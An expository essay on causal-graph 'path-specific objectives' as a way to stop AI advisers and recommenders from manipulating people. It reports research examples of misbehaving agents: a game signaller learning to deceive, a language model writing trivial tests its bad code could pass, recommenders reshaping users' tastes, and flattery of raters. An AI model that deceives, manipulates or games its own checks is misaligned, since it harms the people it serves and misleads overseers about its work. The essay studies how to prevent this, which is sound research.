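# Telling Legitimate Influence from Manipulation by Labelling Causal Paths

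## The question and the causal terms it needs

An AI system that advises people or recommends things to them changes what they believe, want and do. Some of that influence is the system's purpose, but some may be manipulation, and a system rewarded whenever a person acts in a certain way gets the same reward for either. Since about 2019 a loose group of researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, has studied this problem with causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. One of their proposals is to mark certain facts about a person as off limits in the graph and give the system no credit for results it gets by changing them. It is an open question whether such marks can separate legitimate influence from manipulation.

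An AI adviser at a savings firm might receive a reward of 1 when a client joins the savings plan and 0 when the client doesn't. The adviser can state the plan's costs, argue that a client without a pension should save, calculate what monthly payments would grow to over twenty years, or frighten the client with talk of poverty in old age and get a signature before the fear fades. All four can change the client's mind, and all four earn the same reward if they work. Most people would accept the first three and object to the fourth, though a calculation can assume an overly optimistic growth rate, and a client with no savings may have some reason to be alarmed.

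### Arrows, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as what the adviser says or whether the client joins. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X can change Y while the other variables stay fixed. The simplest graph of the adviser is a chain:

what the adviser says → what the client believes → whether the client joins → the reward

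A chain of arrows like this is called a path. A variable in the middle of a path is a mediator, because the earlier variable affects the later one through it. No path may lead back to the variable where it started.

Whether an arrow is direct depends on which variables the modeller includes, so *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) defines direct causation relative to a chosen set of variables. If the modeller leaves out the client's beliefs, a single arrow runs from what the adviser says to whether the client joins, although nothing about the client has changed. The claim that some influence goes "through the client's beliefs" therefore only makes sense if the model includes those beliefs.

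This dependence came up in the comments on *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, a post by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues. A commenter objected that something has to decide how to divide the world into parts before anyone can talk about causes. The reply was that the variables do define a frame of reference, but causation is objective once there is a clear way to observe each variable and a clear way to set it. This condition is easy to meet for a sprinkler, which has a switch, but harder for a client's beliefs, because in practice one sets a belief by telling the client something, and how one tells them is what is in dispute.

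An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces whatever normally determines X with the fixed value x and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. This helps separate causes from correlations. Suppose the firm's records show that clients who saw the calculation joined more often. The calculation may have persuaded them, or clients who were already keen may have asked to see it. Distinguishing these explanations requires an intervention in which the adviser shows clients the calculation whether or not they ask.

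Carey (2024) illustrates the difference with numbers in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. A sprinkler is on half the time, and when the grass is healthy there is a 90 per cent chance that the sprinkler is on. If a gardener lays healthy turf by hand, the chance that the sprinkler is on remains 50 per cent, because laying turf does not affect the sprinkler. But turning on the sprinkler by hand raises the chance of healthy grass to 90 per cent.

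Suppose a particular client heard the alarming speech and joined, and we want to know whether she would have joined if the adviser had only stated the costs. Answering this counterfactual question also requires a structural causal model. In such a model, a fixed rule determines each variable from the variables with arrows into it and a background factor, and all chance comes from the background factors. We first use what actually happened to update our view of those factors (what sort of client she is). We then intervene, replacing the speech with a statement of costs, and run the rules forward to see whether she joins.

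Experiments can leave the answer open. Suppose trials find healthy grass on 90 per cent of plots with the sprinkler on and 10 per cent with it off. There are at least two possible explanations. Nine plots in ten may need sprinkling, while the tenth thrives only when dry. Or eight in ten may need sprinkling, while one thrives regardless and one dies regardless. Both explanations predict the same trial results, but they can differ about a particular plot. Suppose the sprinkler is on at half the plots, chosen at random, and we ask whether a plot that is healthy now would be healthy with the sprinkler on. The chance is 90 per cent under the first explanation and 100 per cent under the second. (Both models are Carey's, but the shares in the second are adjusted slightly because his printed figures do not quite give matching trials.) A question that combines two incompatible interventions on the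 same case is called a "cross-world" question. Critics object that answering such questions requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. Carey accepts that effects along particular paths belong to this class, and the proposal to ignore some of an adviser's influence depends on those effects.

Measuring an effect along one causal path requires one counterfactual inside another. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Going online changes attendance, which affects test results, and it can also affect test results in other ways. To isolate the effect through attendance, we suppose that the lecture stays in the hall but attendance is what it would have been had the lecture gone online. The test result $T$ in that case is a nested counterfactual, written $T_{A_l}$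 in the paper, where $A_l$ is the attendance $A$ that would follow from putting the lecture online ($l$).

### Adding a decision and a reward

The causal terms so far don't distinguish an agent that makes choices, like the adviser, from a process that doesn't, like the weather. A causal influence diagram does this by sorting the variables into three kinds. Decision nodes are the variables the agent chooses, utility nodes are the ones its objective adds up (for the adviser, the reward), and chance nodes are all the rest. Unlike other arrows, an arrow into a decision node shows what information the agent has when it chooses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI models to report what they know, still sets up its problem in these terms.

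Every node except the decision has a function. In the adviser example, one function gives the client's beliefs from what the adviser says and what the client is like, another gives the client's choice from those beliefs, and a third turns the choice into 1 or 0. The decision node is a decision because it has no function. A policy fills that gap with a rule for what to do given each piece of information, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total utility. A diagram with functions that support counterfactuals is called a *structural* causal influence model, while the bare diagram shows only the nodes and arrows. Some of the conclusions below follow from the arrows alone, and others depend on the functions.

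The approach assumes that the agent is capable enough to find actions that advance its objective. This assumption makes it possible to predict the agent's behaviour without examining its internal workings. Carey and colleagues compare this to predicting that a chess player will go after the opponent's queen without knowing how the player thinks.

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when changing that variable by its action would change its reward. The incentive is "instrumental" because the variable matters as a means. An earlier definition required only that the agent would gain if it could set the variable at will. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring it about. Carey and colleagues therefore require both that the agent would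 benefit from controlling the variable and that its decision can affect the variable.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, put the definition as a thought experiment. Give the agent two copies of its decision. The first copy affects the world only through the variable X, and the second affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy would change the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some situation $c$ that the agent could find itself in and some alternative action $a$ such that

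$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a} \mid c\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid c\,].$$

The right side is the utility the agent expects from following its policy. The left side is a nested counterfactual like the lecturer's, in which the agent acts as before but X takes the value it would have had under $a$. The condition requires only that the two sides differ, not that the alternative be better.

Checking this directly would require knowing all the functions, but *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a test that needs only the arrows. For a diagram with a single decision, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive over X exactly when a directed path runs from the action through X to the reward, where X may be the reward itself. If there is no such path, no choice of functions can produce the incentive. "Admits" means only that some choice of functions would produce it, so the functions in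 a given case may not.

For the lecturer, who wants good test results, attendance and the results themselves meet the criterion. Student illness does not, because the lecturer's decision cannot affect it, although it does affect attendance. Reviews of the lecturer's latest paper also fail the criterion, because the decision cannot affect them and they would not raise test scores.

The test gives only a yes or no answer, and Everitt and colleagues leave measuring degrees of influence to future work. It also assumes that the causal arrows are correct. It covers a single decision, but an adviser usually talks to a client over many turns. One could treat the whole conversational policy as one decision, but then the test can't show which turn carries the incentive. Another option is to hold every turn but one fixed, which is unrealistic if later turns would adapt.

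### The test applied to the adviser

We can add two details to the adviser's graph. The client's income affects both what the client believes and what the adviser says, since the adviser can see it. The adviser can also offer to fill in the forms, which makes joining easier without changing what the client thinks of the plan. The test does not flag income, because the adviser responds to it but cannot change it. It flags the paperwork, which lies on a path from the adviser's action to the reward. It also flags the client's beliefs, because what the adviser says affects those beliefs, which affect whether the client joins and therefore the reward.

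That last result is the same whether the adviser informs by stating the costs or frightens by sounding the alarm. These are two values of a single decision node, and the node has the same outgoing arrows for both.

The full definition, which uses the functions as well as the arrows, also fails to separate informing a client from manipulating her. Suppose the adviser can either say nothing or state the costs, and the client joins only after learning that the costs are lower than she had feared. The optimal policy is to state them, and the reward is 1. If her beliefs had been what silence would have left them, the reward would have been 0. Because the two rewards differ, the adviser has an incentive over her beliefs. Now suppose that the adviser can either say nothing or sound the alarm, and the client joins only when frightened. The rewards are again 1 and 0, so the adviser has the same incentive.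 Even silence can involve this incentive. If the costs are high and a client who knew them would walk away, the optimal policy is to keep quiet. The reward is then 1, but it would have been 0 if she had believed what disclosure would have led her to believe.

Modelling the client in more detail doesn't distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation either. Suppose the modeller replaces "beliefs" with two variables, the client's estimate of the costs and the client's fear of poverty. Each variable then has its own path to the reward, and the test flags both. The paths are distinct because the modeller separated them, but the incentive alone still gives no reason to object to one and accept the other.

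I would not call this a defect in the test, which has the narrower job of locating what an agent could gain by influencing.

Its designers mostly had content recommenders in mind, where finding the incentive was close to finding the problem. A recommender rewarded for clicks can do well by making its users' tastes more predictable, and hardly anyone thinks it should be changing their tastes at all. An adviser is different because its job is to change beliefs.

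### The proposal and its two questions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start with the recommender, where they think it looks hopeless, and perhaps improper, to write a reward for the "right" preferences. They propose treating parts of the world such as these preferences, or a person's political beliefs, as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and that deliberate influence easily harms them. The designer then trains the agent on a path-specific objective, which credits an action only for its effects along approved paths, those that avoid the delicate variables. When scoring an action, the objective holds each delicate variable at a baseline value, usually the one it would have had under some default action, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

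An agent with no incentive to influence a delicate variable may still change it as a side effect of pursuing something else, and the scheme does not penalise it for that. Carey, Fox and Everitt contrast this with impact measures, which penalise change itself and so make the agent try to avoid it. A path-specific objective only stops the agent from trying to cause change. It is therefore safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives any amount of fumbling.

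In the adviser example, giving all the client's beliefs the same label doesn't work. If the designer declares them all delicate, the adviser gets no credit for either frightening or informing the client, and can earn it only by filling in forms. If the designer leaves them all unmarked, the adviser gets as much credit for frightening her as before. The designer needs finer labels that mark some of what goes on in the client's head as approved and some as not.

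Work on fairness offers a precedent for labelling paths. Carey, Fox and Everitt take a graph of a system that screens job applications and mark some of the arrows between an applicant's gender and the system's prediction as fair and others as unfair. A fair predictor must not respond to gender along the unfair arrows. Somebody has to judge which arrows are fair, because the graph doesn't determine, for instance, whether an effect that runs through the applicant's degree is acceptable.

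For the adviser, the same judgement raises two questions. The practical one is whether a designer can find variables in a person that separate stating costs from causing alarm, and learn enough about the arrows between them to score an action. The other, which would remain even with a perfect graph, is whether the causal path is enough to determine if influence is legitimate. Philosophers contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which is influence by evidence and argument that the person can assess, but they disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some of their answers depend on things other than the route the influence takes through the person's mind. If one of those answers is right, two acts of influence could follow the same approved path and only one be legitimate.

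## How an objective ignores an unapproved path

Farquhar and colleagues leave the world as it is and change only how the designer scores the agent's actions. A client may still sign out of fear, but the adviser gets no credit for the signature.

### Scoring a single action

The designer divides the state of the world into a delicate part, $Z$, and a robust part, $S$, which is everything else. For the savings adviser, $Z$ could be the client's fear of poverty, and $S$ could include whether her forms are complete. The designer then picks a default action, such as keeping quiet, and works out how afraid the client would have been if the adviser had taken it. The designer scores any other action by the reward it would earn if it had its usual effect on the forms while the client's fear stayed at the default level.

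Suppose a client joins if she is afraid or if somebody completes her forms, but not otherwise. Alarming her and completing her forms both earn a real reward of 1. However, the objective scores each action as if she were calm, as she would have been had the adviser kept quiet. Alarming her therefore scores 0, because a calm client with blank forms doesn't join. Completing her forms scores 1, because a calm client with complete forms does. An adviser that learns from these scores completes the forms and has no incentive to alarm her.

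In symbols, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward over the episode and $\bar a$ is the default action. $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ denotes the values the delicate variables would take under the default action, in bold because it covers all of them at every later time step. The policy $\pi$ determines the agent's later actions, so the designer can judge one decision at a time. The background factors $\epsilon$ include the type of client, and the agent looks for the action with the highest average score over the clients it might meet. A path-specific effect is strictly this score minus the utility of the default action, but subtracting that utility doesn't change the ranking of actions because it is the same for all of them.

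Holding $Z$ at its default value is different from leaving it out of the reward. The adviser's original reward counted only joining, but it still gave the adviser a reason to frighten the client, because fear affects joining. With $Z$ held at its default, the score still depends on how afraid the client would be if the adviser stayed silent. If something in the newspaper has already frightened her, she would be afraid under silence too. She then joins whatever the adviser does, so every action scores 1 and the adviser gains nothing by adding to her fear.

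Over a longer exchange, the designer has to cut more than the arrow from the action to the fear. The adviser could send the client a film about destitute pensioners. This changes only her inbox at first, but it can affect her fear when she watches the film the next day. The paper's construction therefore removes the arrows into later values of $Z$ from both the agent's actions and the robust state. Arrows out of $Z$ stay in place and carry the default value.

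Without further assumptions, experiments cannot identify path-specific effects that extend over several time steps. A designer can build a simulation that satisfies those assumptions, because they write every function and can rerun the same client with the same background factors.

### Labelling a variable or an arrow

Declaring fear delicate cuts every path through it, whether the fear came from an alarming speech, a film, or a plain statement of costs that worried her. The designer can also label a single arrow. Farquhar and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of path-specific effects, in which each variable receives real values along the approved arrows and default values along the others. One variable can therefore pass its real value to one neighbour and its default value to another.

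Suppose the client's estimate of the costs affects her decision both directly and through her fear. If the designer declares the estimate delicate, a truthful statement of the costs adds nothing to the adviser's score. If the designer cuts only the arrow from the estimate to the fear, the adviser gets credit for what the client concludes from the figures but not for the worry they cause. The score is then calculated for a hypothetical client who knows the real costs but feels as she would have felt without hearing them. An alarming tone of voice affects her fear through a different arrow, so the adviser still gets credit for that effect unless the designer cuts that arrow too.

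Labelling an arrow doesn't help if the arrow carries both influence the designer wants and influence the designer wants to avoid. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) encountered this problem in two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. In one, a signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A target sees the move, but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Without any safeguard, it learned to defend even when weak, and the target was fooled into not attacking. The researchers then cut the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's. The signaller could then get only the 1 point for the move that matched its strength, so it learned to play honestly.

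In the other game, the signaller knows a number that the target must guess. It usually earns its reward when the target guesses correctly, but one time in ten it can earn more by steering the target to a wrong number. Cutting the arrow between signaller and target removed any reason to lie or to tell the truth, so the signaller learned nothing. It did learn to report honestly under a rival method, which rejected any candidate policy that tested as deceptive. That method needed a definition of deception and a check of every possible situation, which is feasible in a game this small. Sahbane and colleagues admit that anyone could solve these games by hand. But cutting an arrow would cause the same problem in a larger game if honest and dishonest reports both travelled along it.

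### Three baselines

The designer also has to estimate the default value of $Z$. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this and consider the default policy the most principled.

| Baseline | Value given to the delicate variable | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | What it would become if a trusted policy made the decisions | A simulation of the whole system that can follow the person under that policy |
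| Assumed natural drift | What a rule predicts from the present state | Knowledge of how the variable usually changes |
| Fixed state | Its value at the start, or when the agent decides | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

Carey and colleagues had already proposed a version of the fixed state for social media. They would reward a content selector for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the selector gets no reward for changing those opinions.

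Under all three, the baseline must not depend, even indirectly, on the action it is used to score. If the savings firm took its baseline from a questionnaire at the end of the conversation, the adviser could change the baseline by influencing the client, and would again have an incentive to do so.

When an adviser's job is to inform a client, a more informative default changes the belief used to calculate the adviser's score but still gives it no reason to inform her. Suppose the client overestimates the costs, and the designer has declared her estimate delicate. If the default is silence, the score is calculated as if she keeps her mistake, so correcting it doesn't raise the score. If the default is reading out an official fact sheet, the score is calculated as if she knows the costs whatever the adviser does, so an adviser that never mentions them scores as well as one that explains them.

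### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small decision problem. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is so slow that the reward is only 1. The short route is worth 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The agent can push the person into the water, which earns no reward in itself, and then take the short route. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person in and collects 10.

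Now the designer declares the person's position delicate and uses the fixed-state baseline. The agent then scores its first move as if the person will stay on the path for the rest of the episode, even if it barges. The short way is therefore worth 0, and the agent takes the long way.

If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent's next decision takes that as its baseline, and the agent uses the short path. In a test of this, the agent had a one-in-ten chance of moving at random at each step. It sometimes barged by accident and then used the open path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. On a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging, the ordinary agent gets −1, the path-specific agent gets 1, and its error-prone version gets 0.9. The agent has no reason to make such mistakes on purpose, because its first move earns no credit for any later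 benefit from the person's fall.

A designer who wanted only to prevent barging could have included the charge of 11 in the reward. The example is simple so that readers can check the answer, but the method is for cases where nobody can specify the charge.

Farquhar and colleagues think that designers often want an agent to respond to changes it didn't seek. I am less sure about this for an adviser. If a client arrives already in a panic, ready to sign anything, the objective gives the adviser full credit for putting the forms in front of her before she calms down.

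### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues' other experiment uses a simulated news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Each recommender learns to predict clicks, and an outer process periodically compares the recommenders and replaces the worst with copies of the best. A recommender whose users have become more predictable tends to win these comparisons, so the selection can favour changing users even though the recommenders don't learn to plan ahead.

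The version of the simulation in the 2022 paper has 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments. It runs for 2,000 steps, with a round of selection every 10 steps, and the researchers repeated it with 100 random seeds. At each step the simulation draws users, more often from loyal types, and the recommender picks an article type for each. A click gives the recommender a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become more interested in the types of article they see. The researchers treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that good service may fairly win loyalty.

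They then recalculated the selection scores with users' interests held at a baseline. The fixed-state version used users' interests at the start. The natural-drift version assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type grows slightly at every step. The default-policy version used a policy that recommended articles at random. All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts compared with no intervention, and the default-policy version slowed it marginally more than the others. The paper plots the drift as curves but doesn't give a figure for the reduction. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed about as fast as before, as the researchers intended. The extra calculation added less than 15 per cent to training time.

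Interests still drifted, even when a recommender chose articles at random, though only somewhat in that case. This drift is unavoidable in the simulation because seeing a type of article always increases interest in it. A recommender that predicts well repeatedly shows people their favourite type, so it strengthens that preference even though it has no incentive to.

A remedy that Krueger and colleagues had proposed shows the same effect. They rotated recommenders among environments so that none would stay to benefit from the users it had changed. In the 2022 experiment, rotation slowed both learning and drift at first. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and the more accurate recommenders caused more drift.

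The simulated interests fail the stability condition because actions taken for other purposes regularly change them. One counterexample is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues expect stability to be hard to prove, and call it an empirical matter of degree. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But those beliefs could still prove unstable, they add, if the articles that most interest people with a certain world view also radicalise them. A recommender that optimised only for interest would then radicalise those readers without any incentive to change their beliefs.

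Carey and colleagues warn of a related problem with proxies. Suppose the designer marks the client's fear as delicate but leaves her sense of urgency unmarked. If the speeches that make her feel urgency are mostly the ones that frighten her, an objective that rewards urgency will produce much the same speeches as one that rewards fear.

The simulation is good evidence that the calculation does what the theory predicts when the graph is correct and the score can use people's interests directly. Its users follow a rule that the researchers wrote, so it isn't evidence of how stable real tastes are.

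### Penalising change instead

An impact measure needs some way to calculate how far the agent has changed a person. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compare a user's actual preferences with "safe" ones. The safe preferences can be the ones she started with, or the ones she would have developed under random recommendations. Their measure is

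$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t)-\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\big],$$

where $u_t$ is her actual preferences at time $t$, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the safe ones, and $\hat r_t$ is how engaging the item she chose is to someone with those preferences. $D$ is large when the items suit the person she has become much better than the person she would have been.

If a designer subtracts $\lambda$ times $D$ from total engagement, the recommender maximises

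$$(1-\lambda)\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\hat r_t(u_t)]+\lambda\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})].$$

At $\lambda=1$ the first term vanishes, and the recommender earns reward only for items that suit the safe preferences. This is close to a path-specific objective, although the user's actual preferences still affect which items she picks. When $\lambda$ is larger than 1, the first term is negative, so the recommender loses reward when she comes to like what it shows her and gains reward by preventing the new taste from forming.

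The savings adviser could face the same incentive. Suppose a statement of costs makes the client curious, so she reads about pensions and changes her mind. An adviser that is penalized whenever her beliefs differ from what she would otherwise have believed has a reason to discourage the reading. A path-specific objective would not give it that reason. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove the incentive to change people's preferences rather than create an incentive to preserve them, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change people.

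A penalty has the advantage of also responding to side effects. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that planned ahead did 35 per cent worse on their measure than one that looked only at the next step. The short-sighted recommender did 40 per cent worse than one trained with the penalty. Where preferences are unstable, as they were in the news simulation, a penalty can reduce the drift that remains after the incentive is gone. The drawback is that it also penalises harmless changes, because no list of safe ones is complete.

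### Later work

No direct test or use of the path-specific objective is known from 2025 or 2026, but *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) mentions keeping a recommender from polarising its users as one application of this kind of causal model.

The most closely related later work is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which tests a training method on language models. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for some code and then the code itself. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests that its own bad code could pass. MONA did not, and the MONA-trained model's code did better on separate tests.

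MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence anything after the current step, so the designer doesn't have to name a delicate variable. For an adviser, this would remove the incentive to lower a client's resistance over several turns to make a later sale. It would not prevent manipulation within a single reply. The MONA paper gives the example of an assistant that tells users what they already believe, and notes that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action.

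## Which facts about a person to declare delicate

A path-specific objective protects people only from influence through the variables its designer has declared delicate. Farquhar and colleagues say a delicate variable should have both subtlety (it is hard to write a reward for) and manipulability (deliberate influence easily harms it). If a designer can write a good reward for a variable, she can reward the agent for putting it in the right state. If a variable is hard to tamper with, an incentive to tamper does little damage. Removing the incentive is safe only if the variable is also stable, so the method suits variables that are easily harmed by deliberate influence but not by accidental influence.

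### Why a reward can be hard to write

Farquhar and colleagues list five sources of subtlety. The first is that a variable's values may have no order. Political views, for example, have no accepted ranking, and it might be unethical to build one into a machine. The second is vagueness. Most people would agree that some attitudes to risk are reckless and others too timid, but few would trust an adviser's programmers to specify how cautious a client should be.

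A reward can also be clear but unenforceable. The paper gives the example of the physical device that calculates the agent's reward. An agent that alters the device may also remove the penalty for altering it. A client's rating of her adviser has the same weakness if the firm uses it as the reward. The firm can ask clients to give lower ratings for flattery, but a flattered client may not do so.

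Sometimes the law forbids the reward. Paying an agent to move the market price of an asset may amount to market manipulation, and a ban on sales commission would forbid rewarding an adviser for a client's decision to buy. The last source is structural. A designer may choose not to reward something because the wider system works better that way. For example, judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences, and a savings firm might stop its adviser from gaining when complaints fall, because the compliance staff rely on complaints to check the adviser.

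The source of a variable's delicacy matters because some sources can go away. A legislature can lift a ban, and better methods of learning what people want could make a vague variable less vague, but they won't produce a ranking of political views.

### Eight candidates

Labelling a fact about a person as delicate removes the reward for changing it, whether the change is good or bad. The table lists eight such facts, each with a service that would no longer be rewarded if the fact were labelled delicate and an abuse that would still be rewarded if it were not.

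| Variable | Service that earns nothing if it is delicate | Abuse that still pays if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | Correcting a client's mistake about costs | Leaving out a fee |
| Preferences | Introducing a listener to music she comes to love | Narrowing her tastes until they are easy to predict |
| Political views | Explaining what a party's tax plan would do | Moving a reader towards views that keep him clicking |
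| Mood | Calming an anxious client so that she can think | Frightening her into signing |
| Attention | Pointing out the clause that matters | Drawing her eye away from that clause |
| Trust in the adviser | Earning confidence with accurate forecasts | Winning it with flattery or false credentials |
| Habits | Helping her to save every month | Making her check the app compulsively |
| Ability to reason | Teaching her how interest compounds | Wearing her down with jargon |

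Factual beliefs fit the criteria worst, because many of them aren't subtle. The plan's fee, for example, is on record, and a correct estimate of it is better than a wrong one. A designer could cut the arrow from the client's estimate to her signature and add a separate reward for the estimate being right. The adviser would then gain by informing her, even if the information made her less likely to sign. The adviser might still neglect facts that the firm didn't check, and this remedy wouldn't work for beliefs that nobody can check yet, such as whether she will be poor at seventy.

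The ability to reason also runs naturally from worse to better, since hardly anyone wants to reason worse. But a firm would struggle to measure this ability during a conversation, and the firm can't use the delicate label to allow improvement while discouraging damage.

Almost every causal path from a message to a decision passes through attention. A client who never reads the statement of costs learns nothing from it. If the designer declares the client's attention delicate and the default is silence, the score is calculated as if she were not paying attention, whatever the adviser sends, so no message can raise it. The designer would do better to restrict particular ways of getting attention, such as alerts in the middle of the night.

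Mood is plainly manipulable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users in which changes to people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. They also cite evidence that hunger and arousal affect how impatient people are and how they judge risk. But because so many things can change mood, it is unlikely to be stable. Declaring mood delicate would remove the adviser's reward for frightening a client, but an honest letter about a pension shortfall could still frighten her just as much if it reached her on a bad day.

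Farquhar and colleagues hypothesised that political views are more stable. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarised, though they followed the news less. This is some evidence that a platform's ordinary operation can change political attitudes. The study isn't a clean test of stability, because Facebook ranks posts partly by engagement and so may already have the incentive the scheme would remove.

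Habits are hard to separate from preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes a loop in which a recommender nudges people to consume something, consuming it changes their preferences, and the new preferences change their behaviour again. A designer who declares preferences delicate but not habits still rewards the recommender for starting that loop. Declaring both delicate would remove that reward, but a budgeting app would then get no reward for building the habit its users installed it to build.

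### Protecting preferences and leaving loyalty open

In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty, because they thought good service could fairly earn it. That is reasonable for a newspaper whose readers return because its reporting is good. But the simulation has no variable for good service, and any click raises loyalty, whatever made the user click.

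Not declaring loyalty delicate can protect users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender whose clickbait gets more engagement today but leaves users disillusioned and less engaged later. The recommender always chooses clickbait if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it plans further ahead, because it would lose users' loyalty. Declaring loyalty delicate would remove that restraint, since the score would be calculated as if users stayed equally loyal however badly the recommender treated them.

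Other ways of winning loyalty may never disappoint the user. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training language models on human ratings may lead them to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Kanwal and Tran mention people who come to depend emotionally on AI therapists and AI romantic partners. A lonely user who returns every night would count as loyal in the simulation. That kind of loyalty is delicate by the paper's own criteria, because nobody can say exactly how attached a person should be to a chatbot, and a system that benefits from attachment may easily encourage too much of it.

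Whether to leave loyalty open should depend on how well users can judge what they are getting. A reader finds out within minutes whether an article delivers what the headline promised, but the savings client may not learn for decades whether the advice was good. Until then, her trust depends largely on the adviser's manner, so the assumption behind the simulation is much weaker for her than for the reader.

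### Whether beliefs come apart

To protect some beliefs and leave others open, a designer has to split them into two groups and calculate the reward from both, so that she can hold one group fixed while the other changes. Beliefs may depend on each other too much for this. For example, a client who hears that the fee is low may conclude that the firm is honest, and then believe its growth forecast as well.

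That kind of coupling is causal, and in principle the designer can handle it by cutting the arrows into the protected belief and running the rest of the model. Logical coupling is a more serious problem. Suppose a client has £50 a month to spare and thinks the plan costs £80. The designer leaves open her belief about the price but protects her belief about whether she can afford it, with silence as the default. The adviser then tells her, correctly, that the plan costs £30. To score this, the designer needs to know what the client would do if she knew the price was £30, knew she had £50 and still believed she couldn't afford the plan. Records of real clients are unlikely to include anyone like that, so the designer has to make up the answer.

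Measurement adds to the problem because, according to Carroll and colleagues, current methods of learning what people want from their behaviour mix preferences with beliefs, moods and biases. Such a method may infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. They think it would be very hard to separate all these factors, and people disagree about where the boundaries lie. Even if the designer could separate out beliefs, she would still have to decide how to use them. For example, she could score each outcome as the person would judge it if the person held correct beliefs.

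These difficulties are serious for any general division of a person's beliefs, but less so for narrow ones. A client's beliefs about the fee have little logical connection to her beliefs about the adviser's qualifications, and a firm could find real clients with every combination of the two. Before labelling anything, the designer could therefore check whether each combination of open and protected beliefs occurs in real people, because a score that depends on a combination that never occurs has no evidence behind it.

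### Preferences that ought to change

Holding a preference at its baseline makes sense only if the baseline deserves respect, and teachers and doctors often think it doesn't. Kanwal and Tran give the examples of civic education, which tries to develop fairness and tolerance, and public health work that treats the desire to smoke as a product of addiction, misinformation and exposure. Suppose an app is rewarded for each day a smoker goes without a cigarette. If her craving is declared delicate and the default is for the app to say nothing, the app gets credit for reminding her to leave the packet at home but not for weakening her craving.

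Carroll and colleagues place the 2022 proposal among objectives that judge outcomes by the preferences a person would have had without the system. They object that such an objective rules out helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. Relying on the preferences a person has at the start is also risky. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a model of what its user, Charlie, initially wants. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them.

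They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious one allows only policies that every reachable version of the person considers at least as good as the system doing nothing. Under this objective, a smoker who resents all interference while craving a cigarette could veto the help she wanted in the morning.

A pair of their examples shows why no single label suits every preference. In one, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob as he is now rates this at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he would rate them at 100 and −100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, three rounds of exposure come to

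$$-100+100+100=100,$$

while three rounds of leaving him alone come to only 30. A system that maximises the total converts him.

In the other example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates nudges when she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's example. In both cases, a path-specific objective with inaction as its default would score influence at −100 and inaction at 10, so it would protect Bob but also stop the trainer from nudging Diana. Without the label, over three rounds, Diana would exercise, but Bob would become a conspiracy theorist.

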